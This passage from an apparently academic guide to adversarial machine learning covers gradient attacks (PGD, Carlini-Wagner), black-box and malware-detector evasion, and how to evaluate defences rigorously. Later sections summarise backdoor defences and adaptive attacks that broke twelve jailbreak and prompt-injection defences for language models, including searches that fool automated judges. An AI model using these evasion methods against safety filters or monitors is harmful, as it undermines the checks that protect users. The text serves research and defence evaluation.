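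For the linear classifier above, the approximation is exact, so the method finds the worst change. On MNIST 3s and 7s, one step raised a linear model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A neural network tested on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The budget was a quarter of the brightness range, so the changes were visible, but people could still read the digits easily.

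A single step works less well on photographs. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports error rates of about 63% to 69% on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, for budgets from 2 to 32 brightness levels. Raising the budget sixteenfold made little difference, so the gradient at the original image is probably a poor guide to what happens further away.

The remedy is to take smaller steps and compute the gradient again after each one. This is **projected gradient descent**, usually called PGD:

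$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which returns every value to the permitted range. If a pixel starts at brightness 100 with a budget of 8, and a step takes it to 110, the projection sets it to 108. With a step size of 2, the attacker could reach the limit in four steps, but usually takes more so that pixels can change direction as the gradient changes. The attacker also repeats the search from several random starting points within the budget.

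Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested how much the starting point matters. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of a handful of images. The runs ended at images that were far apart but had very similar losses. After experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs, they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. They allow that there may be rare, much worse changes that gradients don't lead to. If PGD fails against a model, the model may still be unsafe, and testing a defence may require an attack designed specifically against it.

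### Searching for the smallest change

PGD fixes the budget and looks for the greatest damage. Carlini and David Wagner instead asked how small a change could be and still produce the label the attacker wants. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they minimise

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'), \; -\kappa\right)$$

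The first term measures the size of the change. In the second, $Z_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$, before conversion to a probability, and $t$ is the target class. Suppose a picture scores 5.0 for cat and 3.2 for dog, every other class scores lower, and the attacker wants "dog". Then $f$ is 1.8, and it falls to zero as the dog score catches up. It stops falling there if $\kappa$ is 0, but if $\kappa$ is 2 it keeps falling until dog leads by 2.

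The constant $c$ balances the two aims. If it is too small, the search barely changes the picture and the label stays the same, but if it is too large, the search changes the picture more than necessary. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a widely used software library, describes a binary search for the smallest $c$ at which the label changes.

Carlini and Wagner make the search easier in two further ways. They write each pixel as $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)$, which always lies between 0 and 1, so they can vary $w$ freely without producing an invalid pixel. They also use raw scores instead of probabilities, because a probability close to 1 barely responds to small changes in the image and so gives the search little guidance. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) lists the use of raw scores among the improvements that let this attack find smaller changes than earlier attacks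 did.

For the linear classifier, the attacker can calculate the smallest change by hand. In the L2 norm, this change moves every input by about 0.024, or roughly 6/255, for a total distance of about 0.76. To change as few inputs as possible, the attacker can instead push 25 of them across the whole brightness range, provided they start at the correct end of it. A monitor that looks for heavily altered pixels might catch the second change and miss the first, so the researcher has to justify the choice of norm in the threat model.

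### Attacks without the model's weights

An attacker who can't see the weights can train a **substitute**, his own model for the same task. He collects suitable images, gets labels from a public dataset or by querying the target model, and runs PGD on the substitute. He then submits the altered images to the target and hopes they **transfer**, meaning they fool the target too. Raising $\kappa$ in the Carlini-Wagner attack makes the substitute misclassify the images with higher confidence. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) notes that high-confidence attacks need larger changes but transfer more often.

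Transferred attacks are usually weaker than direct ones. Mądry and colleagues trained networks on attacked images to make them more robust. Their MNIST network was more than 95% accurate against transferred examples but 89% accurate against the strongest white-box attack. Their CIFAR-10 network was 64% and 46% accurate, respectively. A student who tests a defence only with a substitute model will therefore overrate it if attackers can get the real weights.

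A **query-based** attack works on the target itself. If the target returns scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing one input slightly in each direction and comparing the losses:

$$g_i \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i, y) - L(x - h e_i, y)}{2h}$$

Here $h$ is a small number and $e_i$ means that only input $i$ changes. The estimate takes two queries per input, or 301,056 for one gradient for the colour photograph. Attackers can use fewer queries by changing many pixels at once in random patterns, but the estimate is then rougher.

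The linear classifier is much easier to attack this way. The attacker uses one query to get the clean score, and one more per input to learn whether brightening it raises or lowers the score. He has to move 766 inputs the right way to flip the decision, so 767 queries are enough.

If the target returns only a label, changing one pixel will almost never reveal anything. The attacker can start with a picture that the model classifies as "dog" and gradually blend it into the cat picture. He finds the point where the label switches by repeatedly halving the interval between the two pictures. He then tries small changes in other directions and keeps those that bring the image closer to the cat picture while the label remains "dog". This can take thousands of queries.

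The student should therefore report the number of queries along with the attack success rate (here, the share of images that fool the target). Gilmer and colleagues note that a social media site might ban someone the first time he uploads a prohibited picture. An attack that needs thousands of queries is useless against such a site, while six tries with a random line might be feasible.

### Why adversarial examples exist

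*On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) briefly reviews the proposed explanations for this vulnerability: the shape of the boundaries between classes, local linearity, features that predict well but are easily disrupted, and several properties of the weight matrices. Some of these may describe the same weakness in different terms.

The linear explanation comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, which argues that neural networks behave enough like the 1,000-input classifier for many small changes to add up. The success of the fast gradient sign method supports this. The explanation also accounts for transfer, because networks trained on the same task should learn similar weights. When a neural network and a simple linear model both misclassified an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. Quirks of individual networks can't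 explain the errors, since a combination of twelve networks still misclassified 91.1% of the altered digits.

The linear explanation is not literally true, though. Many networks consist of flat pieces joined at bends, and if the explanation held exactly, an image and its altered version would lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie on different pieces, with more bends in the attack's direction than in a random one. The loss may still rise fairly steadily if the bends are slight, so the arithmetic could hold approximately. Mądry and colleagues also found successful changes that pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, which a single gradient step would never produce. Local linearity explains why an attack that takes little compute works so often, but it doesn't explain every adversarial example.

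Another explanation is based on the number of dimensions. Suppose that every coordinate of an input is drawn independently from a standard bell curve, and that a classifier errs on 1% of inputs. Then at least half of all inputs lie within a distance of 2.33 of the error region, whatever its shape. This follows from an **isoperimetric inequality**, a theorem about how small the border of a region can be for its volume. With 150,528 dimensions, a typical input has a length of about 388, so a change of 0.6% of its length can reach an error. If the classifier errs on just one input in a hundred million, the distance is still only 5.6.

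The main weakness of the argument is that photographs aren't distributed like random noise. Gilmer and colleagues describe a similar result for an artificial dataset and note that nobody had shown an equally tight one for images. Recent theoretical work focuses on the networks instead. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies this kind of theorem to convolutional networks, a type commonly used for images, with random weights. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* pursues a similarly general claim. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its sensitivity can't come from bad training data. But it also hasn't learned any correct answers that an attack could change, and training might make a network more or less sensitive.

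*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) also attributes adversarial examples to high dimension, in this case the dimension of a network's concepts, which are the sets of inputs it places in each class. If these sets extend in far more directions than the human concepts do, an attacker has many ways to move an input from one set to another. This idea fits an older result in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, which reports that a digit-recognition network assigned a probability above 50% to a digit in 98.35% of images that contained only random noise. In 2019, David Stutz and colleagues found adversarial examples among realistic images. Another explanation discussed in the 2026 paper, that networks fail only on images unlike anything in their training data, therefore can't be the full explanation.

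A third kind of explanation is that networks learn patterns people don't notice. Standard training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, including faint textures. An attacker who alters such a pattern in a picture of a cat changes the evidence the network relies on, while a person still sees a cat. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested this explanation in 2019. They altered pictures until a network misclassified them, for example changing a picture of a dog until the network classified it as a cat, and relabelled each picture with the wrong class. They then trained a second network only on these pictures. It recognised ordinary pictures far better than chance, so the altered patterns must carry real information about the classes. This also helps explain why attacks transfer between networks, since separately trained networks can learn the same patterns.

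In 2025, two groups looked for the cause in how networks store features. A network often represents more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call **superposition**. Three features in a plane, for example, can't all be at right angles to each other. If their directions are 120 degrees apart, raising one by 1 lowers the other two by 0.5 each. An attacker can use this interference to alter one feature by changing another.

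Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, showed that superposition is enough to make small artificial models vulnerable. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggested that it may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In toy models, they found that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and that changing robustness changed the amount of superposition. In ResNet18, a real image network, they tested only the second effect and found that training for robustness changed the amount of superposition. A common cause of both changes could also explain that result. Testing whether superposition causes vulnerability in a full-sized network would require reducing superposition, leaving the rest of the training unchanged and measuring robustness,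 which could make a good thesis chapter.

### Files, sentences and physical objects

The attacks above produce a list of numbers. That is enough for a digital image, because the pixel values are the image, but a malware detector first converts a program into features, such as the permissions it requests. The attacker can calculate which features he wants, but he still needs a working program that has them. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the set of real objects the **problem space** and the set of numerical descriptions the **feature space**.

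Turning features back into an object is hard because many programs can share the same features, and some combinations of features match no program. The attack may require removing network access from a program that can't work without it. With text, it may produce a point between the numerical codes of two words, where no word exists. Using the nearest real word instead may change the meaning of the sentence.

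Pierazzi and colleagues ask anyone designing such an attack to state which changes the attacker can make, what the altered object must still do, whether it would look normal to a person, and whether it would survive routine processing. The table gives examples, mostly from their comparison of earlier work.

| Object | What has to stay intact | What may undo the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Digital photograph | What a person sees in it | Compression, noise filters |
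| Printed spectacle frames meant to fool face recognition | The wearer stays recognisable and the frames look real | Different lighting or camera distance |
| Sentence | Its meaning | Spelling correction |
| PDF file | It opens and does what it did before | Removal of unneeded objects, such as fonts |
| Source code with a disguised author | It runs the same way and looks handwritten | Automatic reformatting |

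Even a possible change can have unwanted effects. Suppose a detector gives a malicious program a score of +1.2 and blocks anything above zero. The attacker finds two harmless features with weights of −0.7 each and expects a score of −0.2. But the code for one of them needs an extra permission with a weight of +0.3, so the real program scores +0.1 and the detector blocks it. Pierazzi and colleagues call such unplanned changes **side-effect features**. If $\varphi$ converts an object into features and $z'$ is the altered object, then

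$$\varphi(z') = x + \delta + \eta$$

where $\delta$ is the change the attacker wanted and $\eta$ contains the side effects, which can help or harm him.

They prove that an attack on the real object can exist only if an attack on its features exists within the same limits. A successful attack on the features guarantees one on the object if the attacker can make every permitted feature change without side effects. This is possible with the pixels of a digital image, but usually not with software. An experiment that alters only features may therefore describe an attack nobody can carry out.

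Pierazzi and colleagues also tested a complete attack on about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018. They assumed the attacker knew everything about the detector. Their program added code from harmless apps to malicious ones without removing anything. They attacked DREBIN, a linear detector, and Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. Most altered apps took less than two minutes to produce. Both detectors missed all of them, though this 100% success rate excludes apps on which the code-editing tool crashed.

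Sec-SVM forced the attacker to add more features, but the altered apps looked much the same as those that evaded the ordinary detector, because one piece of transplanted code can add many features at once. Counting changed features had made the defence look stronger than it was. Sec-SVM was also worse at catching unaltered malicious apps. Of the 5,952 in the test set, the ordinary detector caught 5,330 and missed 10%, while Sec-SVM caught 4,108 and missed 31%.

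## Testing whether a defence works

A weak test can make any defence look stronger than it is, as happened when the malware detector Sec-SVM was tested by counting changed features. An attack may fail because the model is robust or because the attack is poor, and the accuracy figure looks the same either way. Pintor (2025), in *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarking of Machine Learning Models for Real-World Deployments*, gives the example of distillation, an early defence for image classifiers. A defended network was 94% accurate under a faulty attack and 0% accurate after researchers fixed the attack.

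Most of the work in testing a defence is attacking it. The tester restates the defence's claim, attacks with full knowledge of the defence, checks whether the search for attacks went wrong, takes the worst result for each input, and reports the resources the test used and the uncertainty of the result.

### Restating the claim

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives an example of a testable claim: the model is 90% accurate when an attacker with full white-box access can change each pixel by at most 0.031 of the brightness range, or about 8/255. "Our method improves robustness" is untestable because it doesn't specify the attacker's access, the limit on the changes or the model's accuracy.

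The tester then attacks the defence only in ways the claim covers. Gilmer and colleagues found that a model that resists small pixel changes may still fail when someone draws a line across the picture. That failure is a good reason to doubt that the model is useful, but it doesn't refute a claim about small pixel changes.

Some claims that a defence works rest on unreasonable restrictions on the attacker. Athalye and colleagues think a convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm, and query the model. They also object to artificial limits on the attacker's computing time, because a model is no more robust if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one.

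The tester also needs the code, the trained weights and all the settings. Only four of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues studied had complete code available at the time. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines, reports that re-implementing the defences took the team five times longer than testing them.

### Designing an attack for the defence

An **adaptive attack** is one designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of it. Running a standard attack on its default settings doesn't count, even if it broke an earlier defence. If the defender changes the defence afterwards, the tester has to start again.

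Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) explain in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* how they designed such an attack on a detector called The Odds are Odd. The detector adds random noise to an image, compares the network's raw class scores before and after, and rejects the image if the scores shift unusually far. Its inventors reported that it caught 71.4% of attacked images.

The detector did catch images made by standard attacks, for two reasons. PGD keeps changing an image until the network is abnormally confident in the wrong answer. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that works, so the image ends up close to the boundary between two classes, where a little noise can return it to its original class. Tramèr and colleagues wanted an image with neither trait. They took an ordinary picture from another class, recorded the network's raw scores for it,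 and searched for a small change that would give the attacked image the same scores. The network misclassified every attacked image, and the detector caught only 17% of them. When they also averaged over the noise during the search, the detector caught none.

They had mainly changed the goal of the search, and much of their advice is about how to choose that goal. A higher loss should always mean a stronger attack. Otherwise even a perfect search can end at an image that the model still classifies correctly. They also advise attacking the whole defence, including any step that cleans up the image first, and finding out which parts matter most. One defence combined three networks and computed four terms for every class, but only one term differed much between classes. An attack on that term alone reduced the classifier's accuracy to below 5%.

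### Gradient masking

**Gradient masking** means that a defence hides the signal that attacks follow without removing the network's errors. Suppose a defence rounds every brightness to the nearest tenth before the network sees it. Pixels at 0.43 and 0.431 both become 0.4, so a tiny change has no effect, the gradient is zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. But raising the 0.43 pixel by 0.03, which is within the usual budget, makes it round to 0.5, and the network may still be easy to fool with many such changes.

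Athalye and colleagues get round this with a method they call backward pass differentiable approximation. The attacker runs the real defence to get its answer, but computes the gradient as if the rounding did nothing. If $g$ is the rounding step, $f$ is the network and $\hat{x}$ is the current image, then

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z=g(\hat{x})}$$

Each step is slightly wrong, so the search usually needs more of them.

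Randomness can hide the gradient too. If a defence resizes each image at random, the gradient for one size may not help with the next. The attacker can average the gradient over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation. Ten draws per step were enough against a defence that switched off parts of the network at random. Gradients can also shrink to nothing or grow out of control when a defence passes an image through a network many times, and the attacker then has to search over different variables.

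A tester can often detect masking from results that shouldn't be possible. Athalye and colleagues list five.

| Result | Why it shouldn't happen | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterative one | The iterative attack could take the same step and then improve on it | The longer search is getting stuck |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can | The gradient is misleading |
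| Random sampling finds errors where the gradient search finds none | Following a useful gradient should work better than guessing | Errors are nearby, but the gradient doesn't lead to them |
| A much larger budget doesn't raise the success rate | Every change allowed before is still allowed, along with many more | The search isn't using the extra room |
| An unlimited budget doesn't reach 100% success | The attacker could replace a cat picture with a dog picture | The attack itself is failing |

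Some defence papers contained these signs in their own results. Thermometer encoding, which turns each brightness into a row of ones and zeros, was reported to be 80% accurate under a white-box attack but only 67% accurate on attack images transferred from another model. In another paper, a group of networks was still almost 40% accurate with a budget of 0.5. At that budget the attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey. The model must then give every image the same answer, so with ten equally common classes its accuracy can't exceed 10%. The paper presented its graph of accuracy against budget as evidence against gradient masking.

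A defence can pass all five checks and still have a masked gradient. The attack's code may also contain an ordinary bug. Pintor's list of failures includes "silent success", in which the search finds an image that fools the model but keeps going and returns a later one that doesn't. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* gives a checklist of common mistakes but says its items are neither necessary nor sufficient for a complete test.

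### Taking the worst case for each image

Suppose a tester has 1,000 images, and the defended model classifies 900 of them correctly when they are unaltered. She runs two attacks, A and B. The model classifies 600 images correctly under A and 580 under B, but only 510 correctly in both cases.

| | Correct under B | Wrong under B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct under A | 510 | 90 | 600 |
| Wrong under A | 70 | 230 | 300 |
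| Total | 580 | 320 | 900 |

The **robust accuracy** is 510 out of 1,000, or 51%. Reporting only the stronger attack would give 58%, which is too high because an attacker can try both and needs only one to work. For $n$ images,

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{a} c_a(x_i)$$

where $c_a(x_i)$ is 1 if the model classifies image $i$ correctly under attack $a$ and 0 if it doesn't. Images that the model gets wrong from the start count as 0. The attack success rate usually has a different denominator. Of the 900 images that were correct at first, 390 fell to at least one attack, a success rate of 43%.

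A different sample of 1,000 images would have given a slightly different answer. The usual 95% interval is

$$0.51 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.51 \times 0.49}{1{,}000}} = 0.51 \pm 0.031$$

or about 48% to 54%. Narrowing it to one point either way would take about 9,600 images. The interval covers only the luck of the sample. If a third attack broke another 100 images, the robust accuracy would drop to 41%, far outside it. A robust accuracy from experiments is an upper estimate, however many images the tester uses.

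Tests of defences that use randomness need a rule for what counts as a successful attack, because the same image can get different answers. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues examined misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit a picture until the model got it wrong. If each try is independent and has a 5% chance of error, fourteen tries will more likely than not produce at least one error. Athalye and colleagues sometimes used a stricter rule, counting an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten. A tester can count a single error or require repeated ones, but has to say which.

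Training the same defence twice also gives two slightly different models. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) therefore reports averages and standard deviations over three runs. One training method, FreeAT, averaged 40.23%, with a standard deviation of 0.33, at a budget of 8/255.

The tester should also report the number of steps, restarts and queries, and the computing time, so that others can judge whether a longer search might have succeeded. The defender should report how much the defence slows the model, since a safeguard that classifies each image thousands of times may be too slow to use.

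### The record of broken defences

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences against adversarial examples from ICLR 2018, nearly all of those at the conference that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The other two trained the network on attacked images, and Athalye and colleagues couldn't push the accuracy of either below what its paper claimed. Since they didn't pick the weakest papers, seven broken defences out of nine is a fair measure of how reliable such claims were at that conference.

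Hardly any defence papers included adaptive attacks in 2017, but almost all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then examined thirteen recent defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and broke all thirteen with well-known techniques. They had chosen the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't show how often defences fail in general. But they reported results for every defence they initially selected. Twelve of the thirteen teams behind the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other team didn't reply.

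The table shows the accuracy of five defences from the two studies, all at a budget of about 8/255. The random resizing results are for ImageNet and the others are for CIFAR-10.

| Defence | How it was meant to work | Accuracy claimed | Accuracy found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training (2018) | Makes the network respond less linearly | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend (2018) | Redraws the image to look more typical | 46% | 9% |
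| Random resizing and padding (2018) | Stops the attacker from predicting the input | 32.8% | 0% |
| k-Winners Take All with adversarial training (2020) | Keeps only the largest signals in each layer | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes (2019) | Combines networks trained on different tasks | 57% | Under 5% |

The researchers who proposed these defences had often tested them with attacks but stopped too early. The random resizing paper called a stronger attack "computationally impossible", but that attack later reduced the accuracy to zero. The k-Winners paper used 20 to 40 steps of gradient search. Tramèr and colleagues ran 400 steps and found that the loss fluctuated without improving, so they averaged the gradient over 20,000 random nearby points at each step.

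Two of the defences also made a good method worse. In the thermometer experiments, adversarial training alone gave about 50% accuracy, but adding thermometer encoding reduced this to 30%. The masked gradient had weakened the attacks used in training, so the network never learned to resist strong ones.

Similar failures have continued. In 2025, researchers found that a widely used form of adversarial training can mask gradients under certain settings, according to the literature review *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026). Another group showed that a defence that uses a generative model to clean up images collapses when the attacker computes the gradient correctly.

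### AutoAttack and RobustBench

If every defence needs its own attack, two defences are hard to compare. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein proposed a common minimum test, AutoAttack, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that set their step size automatically and use different losses. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that succeeds. The fourth, Square Attack, alters random square patches and uses only the model's scores, so it can still work when the gradient is useless. The user has nothing to tune, so they can't accidentally choose settings that favour the defence. Talluri reports that Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 models and found lower accuracy than the original papers in all but one case, often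 by more than 10 points.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. In April 2026, its leading model for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 was 93.68% accurate on clean images and 73.71% accurate under attack. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the leading model was 75.22% accurate on clean images and 42.66% accurate under attack. *VanillaBench* (2026) collected all 98 models on the CIFAR-10 list, and the most recent dated from 2024.

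A model using a method called MeanSparse would have ranked first on both lists if AutoAttack had been the only test. MeanSparse adds a step that removes small variations from the signals inside a trained network. The model scored 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 44.78% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the extra step lowered these scores to 73.10% and 42.25%, which put it second on both lists. The gap between first and second on CIFAR-10 is only 0.61 points, or 61 images in a test set of 10,000, so the order there means little.

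RobustBench deals with this by also listing the lowest accuracy anyone has found and flagging models for which AutoAttack may be unreliable. But someone has to write the adapted attack first. A student should use AutoAttack to catch weak defences early and to compare her model with older ones, but she should still try to break her model by other means.

### Reporting a curve instead of one budget

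RobustBench ranks models at one budget, usually 8/255 for CIFAR-10. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) propose measuring accuracy over the whole range of budgets. The tester finds the smallest change to each image that fools the model, and this one set of searches gives the accuracy at every budget. If the smallest changes for four images are 2, 5, 9 and 20 brightness levels, the robust accuracy is 75% at a budget of 4, 50% at a budget of 8 and 25% at a budget of 16.

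The choice of budget can change the ranking. When Scionis and colleagues tested budgets other than RobustBench's usual ones, 17 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by at least five places in the L2 norm, and all ten ImageNet models shifted by at least two in the max norm. The change can be abrupt. The FreeAT method mentioned above had an accuracy of 28.04% at 12/255 but zero at 16/255, where training on PGD attacks still gave 22.29%.

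One group of researchers runs a large pool of attacks and takes the smallest successful change that any of them finds for each image, which they call the attack frontier. Running the whole pool takes a lot of computation, so a program selects a few attacks that come close to the frontier for a given number of queries. On 13 defences not used in the selection, a set limited to 4,000 queries per image matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 in the L2 norm, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566 queries per image. In the max norm, the selected sets matched or beat AutoAttack on at most 10 of the 13.

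To rank defences without choosing a budget, they compare each curve with the best accuracy that any tested defence achieved at each budget. But a new defence can change the scores of the old ones, and the average includes budgets that may not matter to the user. If a threat model justifies a particular budget, accuracy at that budget is still more useful. The best accuracies also depend on the attacks in the pool, so a defence that masks the gradient in a new way could defeat every attack and look excellent.

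### Defences against backdoors

Research on backdoors repeats many of these mistakes. A backdoor may stay hidden until a trigger appears, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. A test therefore needs to measure at least the model's accuracy on clean inputs and how often inputs with the trigger produce the attacker's chosen result.

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025. More than 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% of the papers used the larger ImageNet collection. Most papers considered only attackers who give the planted images wrong labels, which makes the images easier to spot. Almost none considered an attacker who knows about the defence, and almost none reported time or memory use. About 80% of the papers came with code.

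Abad and colleagues also ran over 3,000 experiments. How well a defence worked depended heavily on the dataset, the network and the attack. On harder datasets and against subtler triggers, some defences did much worse than their published results. The researchers recommend testing how a defence affects a model with no backdoor, because users won't know in advance whether theirs has one. A defence that damages clean models might do more harm than good if backdoors are rare.

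### Twelve defences for language models

Many papers on language models went back to fixed tests, in which researchers collected prompts that had worked against earlier models and checked whether a new defence stopped them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve such defences against attackers who could adapt. The team, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, presented the work at USENIX Security in 2026.

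Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks and others prompt injection. Against each one, the team used whichever of three methods seemed most likely to succeed: gradient search, reinforcement learning, or a search in which another language model proposes changes. They also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. They assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power and checked the successful attacks by hand.

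| Type of defence | Number tested | Result of the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | 3 | Success rates of 95% or more |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | Success rates of 96% to 100% |
| A separate detector | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for the fourth |
| A check that relies on a secret | 2 | 95% for one; the other failed in every case |

The success rate is the share of test cases in which the attack reached its goal. Most of the original papers reported rates near zero. Against one of the defences that relied on a secret, the search succeeded in 95% of cases when the attacker knew how the defence worked, and still in 76% when the attacker knew nothing about it.

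The automated search succeeded on 69% of a selected group of cases, while the human participants together succeeded on all of them. A test that uses only automated attacks can therefore miss weaknesses that people find. The result doesn't mean that a typical person is better than the search, because hundreds of people had many more ideas to try than one program.

Nasr and colleagues picked well-known defences and tested each with its original benchmark where possible, so the rates can't be used to rank the defences. They say they studied only whether each defence could be broken, so the rates also don't measure how much effort an attack takes. They still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

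### When a language model judges the result

A jailbreak experiment can produce thousands of answers, and researchers often leave it to another language model to decide which of them are harmful.

Even a fairly good judge can distort the result. Suppose it recognises 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, and that 50 of 1,000 attempts really succeeded. The judge will count 45 of the real successes and 95 of the failures as successes, so the measured success rate will be 14% instead of 5%. The error grows if the attacker can keep trying. Suppose an attack makes up to 20 attempts at each target and stops when the judge reports a success. If the judge's mistakes are independent, they alone would produce a "success" on 88% of targets.

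An automated judge's errors may not be independent, because a search that uses the judge's score will favour any kind of answer the judge gets wrong. Nasr and colleagues found that automated judges could be fooled this way, so they checked their results by hand.

The judge's error rate can also differ from the one its developers measured, because attacks can produce garbled text unlike anything in the judge's original test, and a judge that works on one model's answers may do worse on another's. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with human labels on answers produced under attack. The judges were poor at separating harmful answers from harmless ones, and their performance varied with the combination of attack and model. A researcher therefore can't measure a judge's error rate once and use it to correct every later result.

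The best solution is to avoid a judge where possible, as in prompt injection experiments where a program can check what the model did. Otherwise, people should label a random sample of answers for every combination of attack and model, without seeing the judge's labels. The sample has to include answers the judge labelled harmless, because checking only the reported successes would not reveal any successful attacks it missed.

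### When a closed model changes

If a company updates its AI system in the middle of a study, the effect of the update can be mistaken for the effect of a defence. Suppose an attack succeeds on 60 of 100 targets in March, and on 30 in May after a student adds her defence. If she runs the attack again in May without the defence and it succeeds on only 35, most of the improvement came from the company's update.

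She can avoid this mistake by alternating between tests with and without the defence, so that an update affects both equally. Running a small fixed set of prompts every week would reveal many changes to the model. The same model can give different answers each time, so she needs several runs to tell a change from chance. She should also record the dates and the exact version name, and save every answer. Other researchers can then check her scoring, even if they can't repeat the experiment because the company has withdrawn the model.

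A closed system is still not reproducible. Nasr and colleagues tested four detectors, including Google's Model Armor, whose details are secret, and nobody outside Google can be sure of testing the same version later. A thesis that needs a commercial system can also include a downloadable one and report separately which findings hold for both.

### Is the standard too harsh for defences?

Zhang pointed out that reviewers ask more of a defence than of an attack, and Athalye and colleagues acknowledge this. A student who has spent two years on a defence may reasonably find it unfair.

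The difference arises because a defence paper claims that no change within a given budget fools the model, so one exception refutes it, while an attack paper needs only one example that works. Reviewing defences more leniently wouldn't make their claims any truer. Tramèr and colleagues also write that most of the defences they broke didn't increase robustness even partially, so most didn't come close to working.

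A defender can, however, make the weaker claim that a safeguard makes attacks harder. If a safeguard raises the number of queries an attacker needs from 100 to 10,000, it doesn't make the model robust in the sense that Athalye and colleagues use, but it could be very useful to a service that closes accounts after 500 queries. An experiment that gives the attacker unlimited queries doesn't test that claim, and a reviewer who rejects the paper because of its result is being unfair. The defender still has to look hard for an attack that needs fewer queries, because the first one that worked may have used far more than the minimum.

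Claims about attacks need testing too. An attack can look strong because its inventors compared it with badly configured alternatives or relied on an automated judge. Pintor describes AttackBench, a project that responded to the many papers each reporting an attack that outperformed all the others. It tested more than 100 attack implementations in about 1,000 configurations, and compared how small a change each one found and how much computation it needed.

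## Designing a defence

A designer can make a model less sensitive to small changes in its input, prove a limit on what such changes can do, screen inputs, or limit the damage when someone fools the model. The right choice depends on the threat model, and each approach supports a different claim about security.

### Adversarial training

**Adversarial training** means training a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to classify them correctly. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each example with the worst loss an attacker could cause:

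$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $S$ is the set of changes the budget allows, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over examples. The maximum is the attacker's problem and the minimum is the defender's. Training alternates between them:

1. Take a batch of training pictures with their correct labels.
2. Attack each picture using the network's current weights. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used PGD with a budget of 8 brightness levels, a random start and seven steps of 2 levels.
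3. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the altered pictures, keeping the correct labels.
4. Move to the next batch and attack the updated network.

The third step treats the altered pictures as fixed, even though different weights would lead to different attacks. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the worst possible change. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but the loss on attacked pictures fell steadily during training.

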